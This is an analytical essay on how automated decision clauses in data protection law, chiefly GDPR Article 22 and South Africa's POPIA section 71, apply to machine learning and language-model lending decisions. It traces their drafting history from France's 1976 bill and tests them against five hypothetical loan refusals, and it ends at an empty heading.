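# How the automated decision clauses of data protection law held up against machine learning

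## What the clauses say and how to judge whether they stayed meaningful

Data protection laws govern how organisations collect and use information about people. Since 1978, some of these laws have contained an automated decision clause, which restricts the decisions a computer may make about a person on its own. The usual example is a refused loan, where software compares an application with a threshold and the bank sends a refusal before anyone there has read the file. Lawmakers wrote the early clauses with files and fixed rules in mind, but much the same wording now has to cover statistical models, programs that write fluent prose, and software agents that handle a case from start to finish.

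In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. When OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions, a position the court rejected.

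### Article 22 in four steps

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) divides the article into four steps: a right, exceptions to it, conditions on the exceptions, and a limit for sensitive data.

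A person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated ..." if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice treats this as three conditions that must all hold: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant.

Scholars argued for years over whether the provision is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition. If people must invoke it, a bank can automate its refusals and deal with the few applicants who object, a temptation Djeffal points out. If it is a prohibition, the bank breaks the law with its first automated refusal, even if no one complains. The Court of Justice chose the stricter reading, calling the provision a prohibition in principle.

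The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down measures to protect the person, or if the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the choice of measures to that law, but the Court of Justice held that they must include the same minimum. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, also mentions an explanation of the decision. Djeffal emphasises the broader duty in Article 22 to take measures that safeguard the person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests", and he treats the listed safeguards as a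 minimum. On his reading, the organisation has to design the whole system around whatever rights and interests it affects, as well as provide the rights that the article names.

The last step concerns the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An automated decision may not be based on these, even under one of the three exceptions, unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of those data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable protective measures.

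The text may change, as EU institutions are negotiating amendments to the GDPR. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position but the European Parliament had not. The clause outside Europe most similar to Article 22 is section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA), which applies only to automated processing intended to provide a profile of the person.

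### People, organisations and systems

Article 4 of the GDPR contains its definitions. The data subject is the person the data are about, who must be a human being in the EU but can also be a company under POPIA, South Africa's data protection law. The controller, called the responsible party in POPIA, is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

A single refused loan can involve two controllers. In OQ's case, SCHUFA calculated the score and the lender acted on it. The Court of Justice recognised that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to her, and the lender, which would, generally does not have that information.

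Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, for instance to repay a loan. SCHUFA's scoring assumes that a person will behave much as people with comparable characteristics have behaved before, so a lender that uses the score is applying information about a group to one of its members.

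In some systems that decide on loans, a person chose every rule. For example, a credit manager might decide that five years in the same job earns 20 points, owning a home earns 25, and 60 points are enough to get the loan. Anyone with the points table can work out why an applicant was refused.

In machine learning, an engineer picks a type of formula and a collection of past loans, and a computer adjusts the numbers in the formula until its output matches, as nearly as it can, who repaid and who did not. The adjusted formula is called a learned model. Logistic regression, a simple and common type, multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, and turns z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the fitted total is 1.2, plus 0.1 for each year in the current job, minus 0.8 for each missed payment. An applicant with two years in the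 job and three missed payments gets z = 1.2 + 0.2 − 2.4 = −1.0, which gives an estimated chance of repayment of about 27 percent. Nobody chose those weights, but there are few enough for a person to read. Larger models, such as neural networks, can have millions of weights, and reading them one by one does not explain a refusal.

A language model is also a learned model, trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A lender can give it a loan application and the bank's credit policy in ordinary language and get back a recommendation with written reasons. The model can do this without having been trained on past loans and without producing a score. It generates the reasons as text too, and they may not match the computation that led to the recommendation.

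### Three kinds of wording

Technology-neutral wording names no technique. "Automated processing," for example, covers both a points table and a language model. The drafters intended this. According to recital 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, protection should not depend on the techniques used, because that would create a serious risk of circumvention. Latvia relied on the same principle in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) gathered on the pending amendments, objecting that a special exemption for AI developers would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality.

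Whether purpose-based wording applies depends on what the processing is for or what it does to the person. "Legal effects" is an example, because a bank that cancels a customer's contract produces a legal effect whether the decision came from a committee, a spreadsheet or a neural network.

Whether mechanism-specific wording applies depends on how a system works or how a decision is made. The word "solely" in Article 22 is the clearest example. If two loan refusals have the same data, letters and consequences, but a loan officer really weighed one of the files, Article 22 covers only the other refusal.

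Wording that depends on a mechanism can miss a new kind of system. German law, as the Court of Justice describes it, has a special rule on scoring, which it defines as the use of "a probability value" about a person's future behaviour in deciding on a contract. A language model that writes a paragraph recommending refusal produces no probability value. The wording of the German rule would therefore seem not to cover it, while "automated processing" easily does.

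The first sentence of Article 22 uses all three kinds of wording. The definition of profiling combines two, since it covers "any form of automated processing" (neutral) that serves to evaluate a person (purpose-based). The safeguard of "human intervention" is mechanism-specific. Some phrases fit none of the three kinds well, such as "explicit consent", which depends on something the data subject does.

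There is therefore no single answer to whether Article 22 held up against machine learning. Its prohibition applies only if a decision meets all three conditions in the first paragraph, so the article is best studied phrase by phrase. This method is limited because judges also consider a provision's context and purpose, and one fact can bear on more than one phrase. In OQ's case, the court considered the lender's heavy reliance on the score when it assessed effects, but that reliance also helped to make the score a decision.

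### Four tests

A clause keeps its reach if its wording still covers what its drafters feared. Djeffal traces those fears through the preparatory papers. A French parliamentary report of 1977 warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". In the early 1990s the European Commission worried about institutions that judge people by their "data shadow", and about computer output that looks so objective that human decision-makers give it too much weight. The word "solely" in Article 22 can exclude this last case, because a human takes the decision.

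A clause is clear if a party can tell without a court whether its wording applies. The GDPR's recitals name legal and practical certainty as a goal, but the word "solely" was unclear in the early years. *The GDPR and Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Knockaert, 2021) contrasts a 2014 judgment of Germany's federal court, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, with the approach of the British data protection authority. On the German reading, even minimal human involvement took a decision outside the rule, while the British regulator looked at whether the involvement made any difference. A bank using the same process in both countries could have received opposite answers. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the Court of Justice gave its interpretation in December 2023.

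A clause resists avoidance if a company cannot escape its wording by making a small change to the process, meaning one that leaves the applicant no better off. The test is to keep the applicant, the data and the outcome fixed and change one feature of the process, such as which company calculates the score or whether an employee clicks to confirm it. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in OQ's case. It refused to treat the score as only a preparatory act, because dividing the work between an agency and a lender would then have opened a gap in the protection.

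Use concerns whether anyone has invoked or enforced the wording. The evidence is complaints, judgments, fines and regulators' orders, which close reading cannot replace. When nobody invokes a clause, it is hard to tell why. Every bank may be obeying it, applicants may never have heard of it, or they may be unable to use it because refusal letters seldom explain how the lender reached its decision. OQ asked the company directly and still did not learn how it had weighed her data.

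The same wording can do well on one test and badly on another. "Similarly significantly affects" has wide reach because it can cover harms that no drafter listed, but that also means nobody can be sure in advance exactly what it covers. Djeffal records a dispute over whether it applies only to decisions that go against the person.

### Five versions of one refusal

This section applies every phrase to the same five invented cases. In all five, the same applicant asks a bank for the same loan, provides the same information and does not get the money. The cases differ only in the process that leads to that outcome.

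Case A takes place in 1978. A clerk types the application into a computer, and a program adds up points from a table that the bank's credit committee wrote. If the total is under 60, the machine prints a refusal, which the clerk posts without reading. Lawmakers of the time could picture a system like this. A later version of it, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, is an example in recital 71.

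In Case B, a credit bureau fits a regression to the records of past borrowers and sends the bank a score for the applicant. The bank's software refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off, and no one at either company looks at the file. Of the five cases, this is the closest to OQ's situation.

In Case C, a loan officer again makes the decision, with the application and a score from a model the bank trained on its own past loans. In 97 of 100 files, the officer makes the decision the score indicates. That figure is equally consistent with an officer who has stopped thinking and one who reads every file carefully and finds that the model is usually right. The files alone will not show which kind of officer made the decisions.

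In Case D, a language model reads the application, payslips and bank statements, then drafts a page recommending refusal and giving reasons, rather than producing a score. An officer reads the page and signs it. The applicant receives a letter with a human signature and reasons specific to her, which is more than she got in 1978, but the officer may never have opened the documents on which those reasons are based.

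In Case E, set in 2026, the bank uses an agent, which is a language model with access to email and the bank's own systems. The agent requests documents from the applicant, sets the terms of an offer and closes the file. Afterwards an employee checks one file in 200, so if 10,000 people apply, no employee looks at 9,950 of their cases. The refusal is hard to locate, because the agent may have asked for a document that the applicant could not supply, then offered a rate that she could not afford, then closed the file because she did not reply.

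## How the wording changed between 1976 and 2016

Article 22 descends from one sentence in a French government bill of August 1976. It barred any judicial or administrative decision involving an assessment of human conduct from being based solely on the automated processing of information. Djeffal reprints the bill with the French and European texts that followed it. All the main versions refer to automated processing and include some form of the word "sole", but legislators rewrote almost everything else.

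### From the SAFARI scandal to the French bill

SAFARI was a French government project, prepared in secret, to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* played on the name with a headline about hunting the French, as Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté*. The government renamed the project, and the prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission. The government also set up a commission to propose safeguards, whose members included senior judges, law professors and the governor of the Bank of France.

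That body, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), looked for cases in which computers had infringed people's liberties and found few. For instance, private agencies offered to warn employers about workers they considered suspect, but they did not yet use computers to do so. The commission concluded that people feared computing more for its potential effects than for its actual ones.

Its report therefore dealt mainly with risks. One was the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. The commission pointed out that the data could be wrong and the reasoning slanted, and that a computer cannot be surprised by either. Its results would still carry authority, and the people using them would have an interest in invoking it. The commission accepted the use of computers to help prepare decisions, as long as a person really exercised judgment before making them. It regarded leaving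 the assessment of human situations entirely to the machine as a *démission*, an abdication.

The commission regarded automated payroll as harmless, because the computer applies precise general rules to objective facts and there is little to interpret. The 1976 bill seems to draw the same line, since it covers only decisions that involve an assessment of human conduct. The commission also warned lawmakers against tying a statute to passing techniques, because some of its vocabulary would be out of date within a few years. The phrase "automated processing of information" fits that advice because it names no machine or method.

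### Why courts got a stricter rule

Article 2 of the Act of 6 January 1978 differs from the 1976 bill in three ways. It covers private decisions as well as administrative ones, so it applies to banks and employers. It covers only processing that defines the person's "profile or personality". It also has a separate paragraph for courts.

An administrative or private decision must not have such a profile as its *sole* basis. The paragraph on courts omits the word "sole", so a judgment must not be based even partly on the profile. Djeffal reads this as a ban on decision support systems, meaning software that advises a person who then decides. The court paragraph was already in the bill as it stood in the French Senate on 17 November 1977 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés*), and the Senate kept it in the final text it adopted that December.

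The parliamentary record suggests why. J. Thyraud, who wrote the Senate law committee's report, had noticed the use of "crime coefficients" in the United States, which Djeffal connects with today's software for predicting reoffending. Thyraud feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", although he conceded that human decisions can be "fallible" too. He also warned of a "flight from responsibility", which worried him most where decisions require interpreting the law, as judges do every day.

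A crime coefficient is advice to a judge, who still hears the case and signs the judgment, so a ban on sole reliance would almost never apply in court. Only a rule without the word "sole" covers this use. Legislators had reasons to want computer advice in offices and banks. The 1975 commission had said it aimed to master computing without paralysing it, and it thought social security, taxation and banking would be slower and less reliable without computers.

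Communist senators proposed a rival bill in October 1977, warning that relying on computers alone could produce a stereotyped image of a person and that computing could serve a police state. In the same Sénat document, they accused the government of caring less about protecting liberties than about giving automated processing an institutional footing. The accusation is partly justified for the paragraph on administrative and private decisions, which allows any use of a profile except as the sole basis for a decision.

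The two paragraphs lead to very different results in Case C, where a loan officer decides with a model's score in front of her. The paragraph on private decisions permits the refusal unless she played no meaningful part in it. If the court paragraph applied to banks, the refusal would be unlawful once the score counted as a profile and formed part of the basis for it, and nobody would have to find out what the officer was thinking. The same would be true of Case D, where an officer signs a page that a language model wrote, if that page amounted to a profile. The court paragraph is clearer and harder to avoid, but it bans relying on good advice as well as bad.

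### Eight versions of one clause

The table lists the main changes, with the French phrases in translation.

| Version | Wording added | Wording dropped |
|---|---|---|
| French government bill, 1976 | Judicial or administrative decisions; "assessment" of human conduct; automated processing as "sole basis" | None (first version) |
| French Act, Article 2, 1978 | Private decisions; "profile or personality"; a separate rule for courts | "Sole", for courts only |
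| Commission proposal, 1990 | A right of the data subject; "personal data" | The rule for courts |
| Commission proposal, 1992 | "Adversely affecting him"; exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises | "Assessment of his conduct" |
| Directive 95/46/EC, Article 15, 1995 | "Legal effects"; "significantly affects"; "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" | "Administrative or private"; "adversely"; "personality profile" |
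| Commission's GDPR draft, 2012 | "Analyse or predict"; consent; "human intervention"; a limit on sensitive data | "Decision", replaced by "measure" |
| Parliament's GDPR text, 2014 | A right to object to profiling; "necessary" for a contract; "solely or predominantly"; "human assessment" with an explanation; a ban on discriminatory profiling | The list of traits that processing might evaluate |
| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | "Decision" again; "including profiling"; "explicit" consent; a right to contest | "Predominantly"; the explanation; the ban on discriminatory profiling |

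Few laws copied the French clause at first. The early German data protection laws had nothing like it, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection. According to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022), the clause entered EU law at France's insistence. Djeffal adds that whether to have such a rule at all was controversial in the Council.

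The Commission's 1990 proposal is nearly a translation of the French paragraph on administrative and private decisions, but it has no counterpart to the paragraph on courts. France had used "sole" in the more lenient of its two standards and applied the stricter one to judges. The Commission adopted only the lenient standard. The 1995 directive dropped the words "administrative or private", which extended the rule to decisions in general, but kept the word "solely".

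The Commission's 1992 draft article covered only decisions "based solely on automatic processing", but the Commission defended it by warning about people who give computer output too much weight. To apply the article to such over-reliance, a court has to hold that a decision was solely automated even though a person took part in it. The French paragraph on court decisions required no such step.

The exceptions date from the same year. The European Parliament proposed to allow automated decisions to which the person had consented, and to let people challenge the "information and arguments used" against them. The Commission accepted exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but refused one for consent. The refusal fits its concern that individuals have no influence over the decisions of powerful institutions. The Commission's text required a lender relying on the contract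 exception to satisfy the applicant's request or take protective measures, which "must include" a way for applicants to defend their point of view. The directive mentions such an arrangement only as an example of a suitable measure, and omits the right to challenge the arguments.

The directive also replaced decisions "adversely affecting" a person with decisions that have legal effects or significantly affect the person. Removing "adversely" left room for dispute over whether favourable decisions count. The new text was clearer for lenders in one respect, because it named creditworthiness among the traits that processing might evaluate, so nobody had to ask, as under the French Act, whether the points total in Case A defined the applicant's "personality".

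When the EU returned to the clause in 2012, profiling had become the main concern, and the Council of Europe had already issued a recommendation on it. The Commission added "analyse or predict" to "evaluate", a wording that describes a credit score more exactly. Its explanatory papers of the early 1990s had focused on the dangers, but in 2012 it wanted to avoid both hampering useful services and driving people away from services through fear of constant monitoring.

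Parliament's 2014 text went furthest in restricting automated decisions. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and it had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after it. The bank in Case B would have broken this rule with every refusal, even if the applicant had consented, because nobody looks at the file. Djeffal considers the text stricter than the French Act.

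"Predominantly" would also have covered some officers who merely follow a score, whom the Commission had worried about in 1992. But it would have been less clear, because someone would have to determine how much of a decision came from the score. In Case C, the officer's rate of agreement with the model would not settle that. A company could argue for years about the threshold for "predominantly". It could also dispute "solely", but it would need to show much less human involvement to succeed.

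Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text. They removed "predominantly" and moved the explanation to recital 71, which is not binding as an article is. A compulsory human assessment became a right to obtain human intervention, so under the exceptions for contract and consent a bank can let software make every refusal and involve a person only when an applicant asks. Applicants also gained from the return of the right to contest a decision, in a broader form than Parliament had proposed in 1992, and from the words "at least", which made the listed safeguards a minimum.

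The negotiators also left out Parliament's phrase about a right to object. Thouvenin and colleagues report that some scholars treat this omission as evidence that Article 22 protects people even if they have not objected. Thouvenin and colleagues preferred to read the article as a right that a person must exercise, but the Court of Justice rejected that reading in OQ's case.

### What the drafters foresaw

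The drafters of the 1970s had seen few automated decisions about individuals. Fifteen years later the Commission still wrote that misuse "may become a major problem in future". Their predictions about people and institutions proved more accurate than their ideas about the technology.

The 1975 commission imagined a business owner who was refused credit after a computer applied a program he didn't know to data he couldn't check. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA is close to this, although by then the law had given her a right to see her data. Thyraud's concern about crime coefficients also proved justified. Djeffal observes that the recent debate about regulating algorithms centred, at least at first, on software that predicts reoffending for American courts.

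The computer's reputation for objectivity has lasted. In 2019, Castets-Renard still had to argue, in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, against the assumption that results produced by machines are free of human bias. Only evidence about how officials and loan officers behave can show whether they defer to those results.

Responsibility became harder to locate, though not in the way Thyraud described. SCHUFA held the lender responsible, not a computer, though lenders generally cannot explain its scores. The 1975 commission came closer to describing this problem when it discussed computer models as aids to decision-making. It wrote that the official in charge usually cannot analyse a model and has only common sense to set against it, so power passes to the specialists who built it. The commission had in mind models of urban transport, river basins and new towns, but power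 shifts in the same way when a lender buys a score.

Automation also grew where the French clause hardly applied. France began processing traffic offences automatically in 2003 with about 50 speed cameras. By 2018 it had some 4,500, which recorded over 17 million offences a year, according to Kayser-Bril, in *France*. A speed camera compares one act with a limit and does not define the driver's personality, so it resembles the payroll program that the 1975 commission thought harmless more than the profile that parliament feared. Speed cameras still affect far more people than a court's sentencing software.

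The drafters were wrong about how the machines would work. The 1975 commission described programs as translations of logical reasoning and wanted that reasoning preserved so that people could check it later. This is sound advice for Case A, where the bank's credit committee wrote the points table. But nobody reasoned their way to the weights of a learned model, so an archive can preserve the data, the training procedure and the weights without containing an argument for the weights. The Commission's 1992 papers mention "expert systems", which typically apply rules collected from human specialists. Learned models don't have rules that someone wrote, but they still fall under "automated processing" because the phrase never required such rules.

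### How the clause spread

France later softened its original clause. In the 2006 consolidation of the *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (JORF, 1978), the clause had moved from Article 2, which now covered the law's scope, to Article 10, in what Kayser-Bril calls a slightly watered-down version with several exceptions. It still had some effect on lending. Kayser-Bril reports that CNIL, the French data protection authority, prevents the full automation of credit scoring and has required companies to check manually before adding anyone to a list of people who have not paid their debts.

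The directive obliged every EU member state to adopt an automated decision clause. The Council of Europe later added one when it modernised Convention 108. Article 9 of the new text, known as Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Convention 108+ did not yet bind any state when Djeffal wrote in 2020.

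The last phrase changes what a lender must do before it can automate a refusal. Under Article 22 one of the three exceptions must apply, but under Convention 108+ the lender apparently only has to consider what the applicant has to say. In Case E, the agent exchanges emails with the applicant before it closes her file. A bank could claim that the agent had taken her views into consideration, and the Convention's wording does not settle whether software can do that.

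Senegal's law of 2008 and Morocco's of 2009 preserve the French distinction between court judgments and other decisions. In both countries, a judgment that assesses someone's conduct may not be based on automated processing intended to evaluate their personality, even if a judge makes the decision. Other decisions are banned only if they rely solely on such processing. Both laws also add an unusual exception, under which a decision about a contract does not count as solely automated if the person had a chance to comment.

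The wording doesn't require anyone to read the comments. The bank in Case B could add a comment box to its application form, let the software refuse the same applicants as before, and fall outside the ban. A judge might well require more, since an opportunity to comment means little if nobody considers the comments. But under the exception, a small adjustment can change the legal description of the process without changing who makes the decision, and a clause should be written to prevent that.

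Article 16 of Uruguay's 2008 law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based on "an" automated processing of data, without the word "solely". Djeffal concludes that this would include decision support, so the officer's refusal in Case C could be covered. But the effects condition is narrower than the European one, because the decision must both have legal effects and affect the person significantly. The next paragraph gives people a right to challenge decisions based only on a computer-generated profile and, when they do, to demand information about the valuation criteria and the program. The European texts also require information about automated decisions, but Djeffal found that only Uruguay's law clearly went further by naming the criteria.

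Clauses in other countries varied. Liechtenstein prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, similar to a rule that EU negotiators dropped from Parliament's 2014 text. Russia gives an organisation thirty days to consider an objection and report the result. Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no automated decision clause at the time of Djeffal's comparison, although all three had joined Convention 108. South Africa's POPIA, adopted in 2013, kept the profile condition that the EU removed in 2016.

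## The profile requirement and South Africa's section 71

A profile requirement limits an automated decision clause to processing that evaluates a person. Software that rejects a loan application because it grades the applicant as a poor risk meets the requirement, but software that rejects one because a payslip is missing does not. The 1995 directive covered only processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. The GDPR replaced those words with "including profiling", but section 71 of POPIA still covers only processing "intended to provide a profile" of the person.

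The difference is partly due to timing. South Africa's president signed POPIA in November 2013, while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR, and POPIA's drafters worked to the standard of the 1995 directive, as Leipsig points out in *Regulating automated decision-making* (2024).

### Whether Article 22 still requires a profile

On its ordinary meaning, "including profiling" makes profiling one kind of automated processing, so Article 22 can apply to a decision that does not evaluate anyone. The EU's data protection authorities read it this way in their 2018 guidelines, which give the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence. Such a fine is an automated decision but need not involve profiling. It would involve profiling if the amount also depended on the driver's habits over time.

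The opposing reading takes "including" to mean "involving". Recital 71 gives it some support, because it describes the right as being against a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. So does the history, since every version of the clause from the French bill of 1976 to the directive was about assessing people. But a recital cannot override an article, and the negotiators could have used the definition of profiling in Article 4 to make it a condition. The wider reading therefore seems better. *OQ v Land Hessen* did not test it, because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which both readings cover.

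If the wider reading is right, a European bank needs one of the three exceptions to let software reject applications for a missing payslip when the effects are serious enough, while a South African bank probably doesn't need an exception.

### Section 71, one subsection at a time

Section 71 of POPIA came into force on 1 July 2020. Subsection 1 bans a decision that has legal consequences for the data subject or affects them "to a substantial degree" if the decision is based solely on automated processing intended to provide a profile.

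The Act does not define "profile". Subsection 1 lists performance at work, credit worthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences and conduct after the word "including", which suggests that the list is open. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, treats these items as examples of decisions with substantial effects, but grammatically they describe the profile. A shop that guesses a customer's preferences to choose which advertisement to show has made a profile, but has hardly affected the customer to a substantial degree.

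Section 71's effects test also lacks the word "similarly", which Article 22 uses to tie other effects to legal ones. Novazi found no South African judgment on "to a substantial degree", and asks whether the applicant's own view of the harm should count or whether the standard should be purely objective. A refused loan would probably meet the test under either approach.

Companies have the same protection as people, because the Act defines a person as "a natural person or a juristic person". A small bakery that trades as a company can rely on section 71 if a bank's model refuses it an overdraft, whereas Article 22 would not protect it. The drafters chose the pronouns in section 71 to match, referring to "his, her or its" credit worthiness but only "his or her" performance at work.

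The Act does not apply to processing that relates to the judicial functions of a court. It also exempts public bodies that process information to prevent or prosecute crime, to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. A South African judge who consulted a reoffending risk score would therefore not have to consider section 71, whereas French legislators in 1978 wrote their strictest rule for judges.

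One of the exceptions in subsection 2 covers a decision taken "in connection with" the conclusion or execution of a contract, which is looser than the GDPR's requirement that the decision be necessary for the contract. The organisation must also have met the data subject's request or taken appropriate measures to protect their legitimate interests. A bank that refuses a loan has not met the request, so it needs the measures to rely on the exception. A bank that grants 60,000 rand to someone who asked for 100,000 has met only part of the request, and the Act does not settle whether that is enough.

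The other exception covers a decision governed by a law or a code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures. The Information Regulator, South Africa's data protection authority, issues these codes under the Act to set rules for one sector, often at the request of an industry body.

Consent is not an exception to the ban in section 71. Novazi mentions explicit consent as one, but subsection 2 does not include it. Under section 11, consent can make the processing of personal information lawful in general, but it does not lift the ban on the decision, so a bank cannot avoid section 71 by having applicants tick a consent box.

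Subsection 3 defines the measures for the contract exception. The data subject must have an opportunity to make representations about the decision, and the organisation must provide "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of the processing to make that possible. A law or code can specify different measures, because subsection 3 covers only the contract exception. The subsection also describes the processed information as relating to "him or her", without "it". The omission looks like a slip, because the duty is owed to "a data subject", but a bank might use it to argue that the refused bakery can make representations without being told the logic.

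Section 71's wording suggests more strongly than Article 22's that the rule protects people whether or not they object. It provides that a data subject "may not be subject" to such a decision, which is the language of prohibition, although section 5 includes this protection in a list of rights. Novazi considers both readings and prefers a prohibition, but wrongly attributes Article 22's phrase "shall have the right not to be subject to" to section 71. The enforcement rules also favour a prohibition. Section 73 treats a breach of section 71 as an interference with the data subject's protection, anyone may complain about it, and the Regulator may investigate without a complaint. Lawyers seem to have taken the same view. An article in Polity's *When machines make decisions* (2019) called such decisions prohibited, and the law firm Webber Wentzel, in *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications*,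 applied the prohibition to a bank that profiles loan applicants.

| Point | GDPR, Article 22 | POPIA, section 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "Right not to be subject", which the Court of Justice reads as a prohibition | "May not be subject" |
| Who has protection | People | People and companies |
| Profile | "Including profiling" | "Intended to provide a profile" |
| Effects | Legal, or "similarly significantly affects" | Legal, or "to a substantial degree" |
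| Contract | Decision necessary for the contract, with safeguards | Decision "in connection with" the contract, if the request is met or measures are in place |
| Other authorisation | EU or national law with suitable measures | Law or code of conduct with appropriate measures |
| Consent | Explicit consent, with safeguards | No exception |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a chance to contest | Representations, with enough of the logic to make them |
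| Sensitive data | Extra limit in the article | No extra limit in the section; general restrictions elsewhere in the Act |

South African law is stricter on consent and covers more data subjects, but European law offers stronger safeguards because section 71 does not require the bank to have a person read the representations.

### The five cases

In Case A, the 1978 program adds up points and prints a refusal. On a narrow reading, a profile is a description of a person that someone could read or keep, and a total of 55 points hardly describes anyone. On a broad reading, the total is a profile because it assesses credit worthiness, which subsection 1 names. The broad reading is more convincing, because the bank uses the total only to assess credit worthiness.

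The score in Case B is clearly a profile, but the credit bureau produces it, and the bank's software only compares it with a cut-off. The bank could argue that its own processing was never intended to provide a profile. *Regulation of automated decision making and profiling*, a chapter on the GDPR and POPIA, similarly distinguishes creating or applying a profile from making an automated decision. But section 71 requires the decision to rest on processing intended to provide a profile, and does not require the same company to do the processing and make the decision. The bank's refusal rests on the bureau's processing, so the argument should fail.

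The loan officer in Case C also has a score, so the profile requirement causes no difficulty. The dispute would be about her part in the decision.

In Case D, a language model writes a page recommending refusal. Nothing in the Act limits "profile" to a number or a set of categories, which would exclude the page, and a page on why the applicant may not repay is closer to the everyday meaning of a profile than a score is. If the page only reported that two payslips were missing, it would not be a profile even on this broader reading.

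Case E, with the software agent, is the hardest of the five. Setting the rate presumably involves judging how risky the applicant is, but closing the file when she does not reply involves only a deadline. On a narrow reading, the refusal is the closing of the file, which does not rest on a profile. On a broad reading, the refusal does rest on a profile, because she did not reply to a rate that was too high and that rate came from a profile. The case with the least human involvement is therefore the most likely to fall outside section 71 on a narrow reading. Haasbroek (2026), in *The Popia problem with agentic AI*, warned that South African companies adopting agents were heading into a compliance minefield.

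### Three harder systems

A bank's model might output only "accept" or "refuse". On a narrow reading, it provides no profile, because its output is a decision and doesn't describe the applicant. On a broad reading, if the model was fitted to repayment records, a refusal is a one-word assessment of the applicant's credit worthiness.

Many such models calculate a probability but don't display it. The logistic regression described earlier gave an applicant a 27 percent chance of repaying. If the bank programs it to print "refuse" for anything under 50 percent, the calculation stays the same and only the display changes. If that were enough to escape section 71, any bank could easily do so.

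A bank can also train a model to choose whichever answer earns more money, without estimating repayment. Suppose a loan of 10,000 rand earns 2,000 in interest if the borrower repays, and the bank loses the full 10,000 if not. With a probability p of repayment, the expected profit is 2,000p − 10,000(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above about 83 percent. For the applicant with a 27 percent chance, the expected result is a loss of 6,760 rand. A model trained on profit alone has to separate likely payers from unlikely ones to do well, even if p appears nowhere in it. The bank could still say that it intended to make money, not to profile anyone. For section 71 to apply, a court would have to treat the sorting of applicants by likely conduct as a profile, whatever the bank called its goal, which the text permits but does not require.

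A fraud filter poses a different problem, because it scores transactions. On a narrow reading, a bank's filter that blocks a card payment has evaluated the payment and not the customer. This is convincing if the filter looks only at the amount and the shop, but much less so if it compares the payment with the customer's usual location and spending, since subsection 1 lists both location and conduct. On a broad reading, even the simpler filter profiles her once the bank freezes her account because of three blocked payments. The answer can therefore depend on which data the engineers included, which customers do not know and which may change with the next update. The exemption for fighting crime would not help the bank, because it covers only processing by or on behalf of public bodies.

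The last system is a language model that a bank uses to copy income figures from payslips. In one file, it adds an unrequested remark that the applicant seems evasive about her employment. The bank's software reads the whole output and refuses the loan because of the remark.

On a narrow reading, section 71 does not apply. The word "intended" refers to the purpose of the processing, which the responsible party determines under the Act, and this bank wanted figures. On a broad reading, a court would infer the purpose from what the bank does with the output, and a bank whose software refuses people because of such remarks is using profiles. The narrow reading is strongest the first time the software does this. After a month of similar remarks, with the software still acting on them, the bank could not easily claim that they were accidental.

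A language model's remark about an identifiable person is personal information, because the definition covers any information relating to such a person. The definition mentions the opinions of "another individual" about the person, and a language model is not an individual, but the listed items are only examples.

On its wider reading, Article 22 works better for all three systems, because nobody has to decide whether a profile exists. The bank's decision is automated whatever the model was for. But the profile requirement usefully excludes decisions that do not evaluate anyone. When a cash machine refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty, section 71 does not apply, and nobody has to argue about effects or exceptions. The requirement also leaves people unprotected when these decisions seriously harm them, as when a pensioner's payments stop because a computer did not register a form.

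### How South Africa has used the section

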